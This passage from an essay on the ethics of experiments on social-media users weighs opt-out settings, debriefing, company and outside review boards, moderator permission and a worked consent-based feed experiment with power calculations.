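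Newer platforms such as Bluesky let outsiders build their own apps and feeds, which makes more experimental designs possible. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) compare seven ways of experimenting: surveys, mock networks, simulated users, browser extensions, posting on ordinary platforms, tests run by the platform itself, and experiments on open platforms. They rate each design on nine properties, and by their estimate the designs that make consent easiest to obtain are usually the least realistic. Open platforms offer a better compromise, but researchers need considerable technical skill to use them and volunteers have to switch to a different app.

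Their worked example is a blueprint for testing warning labels on misinformation, not a completed study. Participants would read an information sheet, give consent and install a modified version of Bluesky, and the researchers would explain everything at the end. To protect people outside the study, the app would only appear to repost misinformation, and it would hide participants' new posts from outsiders. This helps with the fourth premise, but it creates a new deception. Participants need to know beforehand that their friends might not see their posts, because one of them might post that her father has died and hear nothing back.

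### A switch in the settings

A company that runs 10,000 tests a year could not send a consent form for each one, but it could let people choose once whether to be in tests at all. Netflix has a setting called "Include me in tests and previews", which applies to the whole account. People who turn it off also lose the chance to try new features, according to BGR. *How to disable being included in tests and previews on Netflix*, published by gHacks, reports that its writer found his account in the programme although he had never opted in.

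A switch like this lets customers refuse tests without closing their accounts, which repairs part of the first premise. But leaving it on is not consent, because many customers have probably never seen it. A platform could instead ask everyone once, with neither answer already selected, and let people choose separately about tests of layout, recommendations and mood. It would lose some participants, and those who stayed might be unusually fond of new features.

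People who agreed to "tests" would still not know much about what the word meant. The company could inform them by publishing a list of completed experiments, with what it changed in each one, for how many people, for how long and with what result. Someone who read that last year's tests included 40 button designs and one attempt to worsen people's moods could then decide whether to keep taking part. The company could publish each entry a few months late so that competitors learned less from it. Condom-Tibau and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for academic research, an app whose users agree to take part in several studies over time.

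### Explaining afterwards

A company that thinks any warning would spoil its results can still debrief people when the experiment ends. This is easy on a platform, even with a million subjects, because a notice in each person's feed can link to the results and offer buttons for deleting their data and opting out of future tests. The experiment loses little beyond the data people delete, though some may complain angrily to the company.

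Even so, Straub and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 30% of papers mention debriefing, though some researchers may have debriefed participants without reporting it. They also cite evidence that publicly correcting people's posts without debriefing them can increase toxicity and the sharing of misinformation, so skipping debriefing may do harm.

Debriefing comes too late to count as permission, as Miller and colleagues point out in their work on placebo studies, so it can't make any of the first three premises true of the experiment that has just ended. But a user who learns about an experiment can agree to let the company keep her data or include her in the next test, because those things are still to come. Debriefing also reduces the harm that the fourth premise leaves out, since a user who learns why her October was so bleak can stop blaming her friends for it.

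### Review by the company or by outsiders

In October 2014 Facebook announced an internal review process for research. Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, promised closer scrutiny of studies that focused on particular groups of people or on deeply personal matters such as emotions. The review panel would include senior researchers as well as engineering, legal, privacy and policy staff. Two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, later described the criteria in *Evolving the IRB* (2016). Reviewers considered how a study would benefit society, users and Facebook, what harm it might do, whether it matched people's expectations, and how the company would protect their information.

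These are sensible questions, and the one about expectations should have stopped the emotion experiment. But the reviewers worked for Facebook, and a benefit to Facebook counted in a study's favour. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, points out that a method can serve a company's goals without being in the participants' interests. Colleagues can catch a careless design faster than an outside board can, so Straub goes a little far in calling reliance on self-regulation "wishful thinking". However, users cannot tell whether the panel has ever rejected anything. Facebook could show them by publishing how many proposals the panel turned down or changed.

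The 2020 election study had more independent oversight. The ethics review board of NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, approved the experiments themselves, whereas Cornell's board had decided in 2012 that it had nothing to review. An outside academic, Michael Wagner, could attend meetings, read documents and comment publicly. But the oversight was not fully independent, because NORC was also running the surveys for Facebook, its client. The academics controlled the design and the conclusions, but the company could say no at several points, according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

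The researchers also considered people who had not agreed to anything. They calculated that the experiments would shift at most 49 votes in the largest state, even if they were as persuasive as a political campaign. They promised in advance to stop any treatment that cut people's intention to vote by significantly more than five percentage points, and a check on 26 October found nothing close to that. Facebook's 2010 voting message changed turnout by about 0.4 points, so five points is a loose limit, and the study's small size probably protected the election better than the stopping rule did.

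Review of this kind mainly repairs the fourth premise. A board can weigh risks to outsiders and insist on safeguards that participants would not think to ask for, but it can't agree on their behalf. Straub and colleagues also warn that researchers may treat approval as a formality, and that boards rarely reveal why they approved a study.

### Permission from a community

Researchers who want to experiment on a forum can ask its moderators for permission, which the Zurich team failed to do. J. Nathan Matias asked the moderators of Reddit's r/science before running an experiment, published in 2019, in which software posted the community's rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. Newcomers were about eight percentage points more likely to follow the rules when they saw them there.

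The moderators' agreement was enough in this case because they could have posted the rules on every discussion without asking anyone. They could not have authorised the invented rape victim in the Zurich experiment, because they had no right to deceive members like that themselves.

Moderators are also usually unelected volunteers, and they may not know what quieter members think. Straub proposes citizen juries and community advisory boards, which could comment on a study before it starts. A randomly chosen jury would represent quieter members better than moderators do. Consulting either takes time, and researchers have to accept that the answer may be no. Like an ethics board, a jury or a team of moderators helps with the fourth premise by protecting the community, but researchers still need to get each member's consent separately.

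### One test run in two ways

Suppose a platform with 100 million users wants to try a calmer feed, which ranks hostile political posts lower. It wants to know whether people feel better and whether they use the app less.

If the platform relies on its terms alone, it picks a million users, gives half of them the calmer feed for four weeks and tells nobody. If people use the app for 40 minutes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 40, this test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 13 seconds in that average (2.8 × 40 × √(2/500,000) minutes). The test may well be acceptable because the platform could reasonably give everyone a calmer feed, but that is Meyer's defence, and the clause about testing adds nothing to it. Nobody outside the team has checked whether any of the million users are children, or whether the software also buries a friend's furious post about being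 evicted.

Suppose the platform instead invites 200,000 adults to volunteer and tells them, "For four weeks we will change how many hostile political posts some volunteers see, to study their mood. You may feel better or worse, and you can leave whenever you like and keep your account." Five per cent accept. An outside board has already told the company to leave posts about personal emergencies where they are, ask volunteers each week how they feel, and explain the results to them at the end.

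With 5,000 people in each group, the smallest change in daily use that the platform can reliably detect rises from 13 seconds to about two and a quarter minutes. The smaller groups affect the measurement of mood much less. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the test can detect a change of 1.4 points, and the hostile posts on X changed anger by about five points. Friends whose posts rank lower in the calmer feed are also barely affected, because only one user in 20,000 has that feed.

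Two minutes a day across 100 million users is more than three million hours a day, so a company that sells advertising has a strong reason to want the larger test. It can still run that test openly. If the volunteers like the calmer feed, the platform can announce it to everyone, switch it on for users in random order and let them turn it off. It would then regain most of the lost precision and also learn how the feed affects people who never volunteer for studies.
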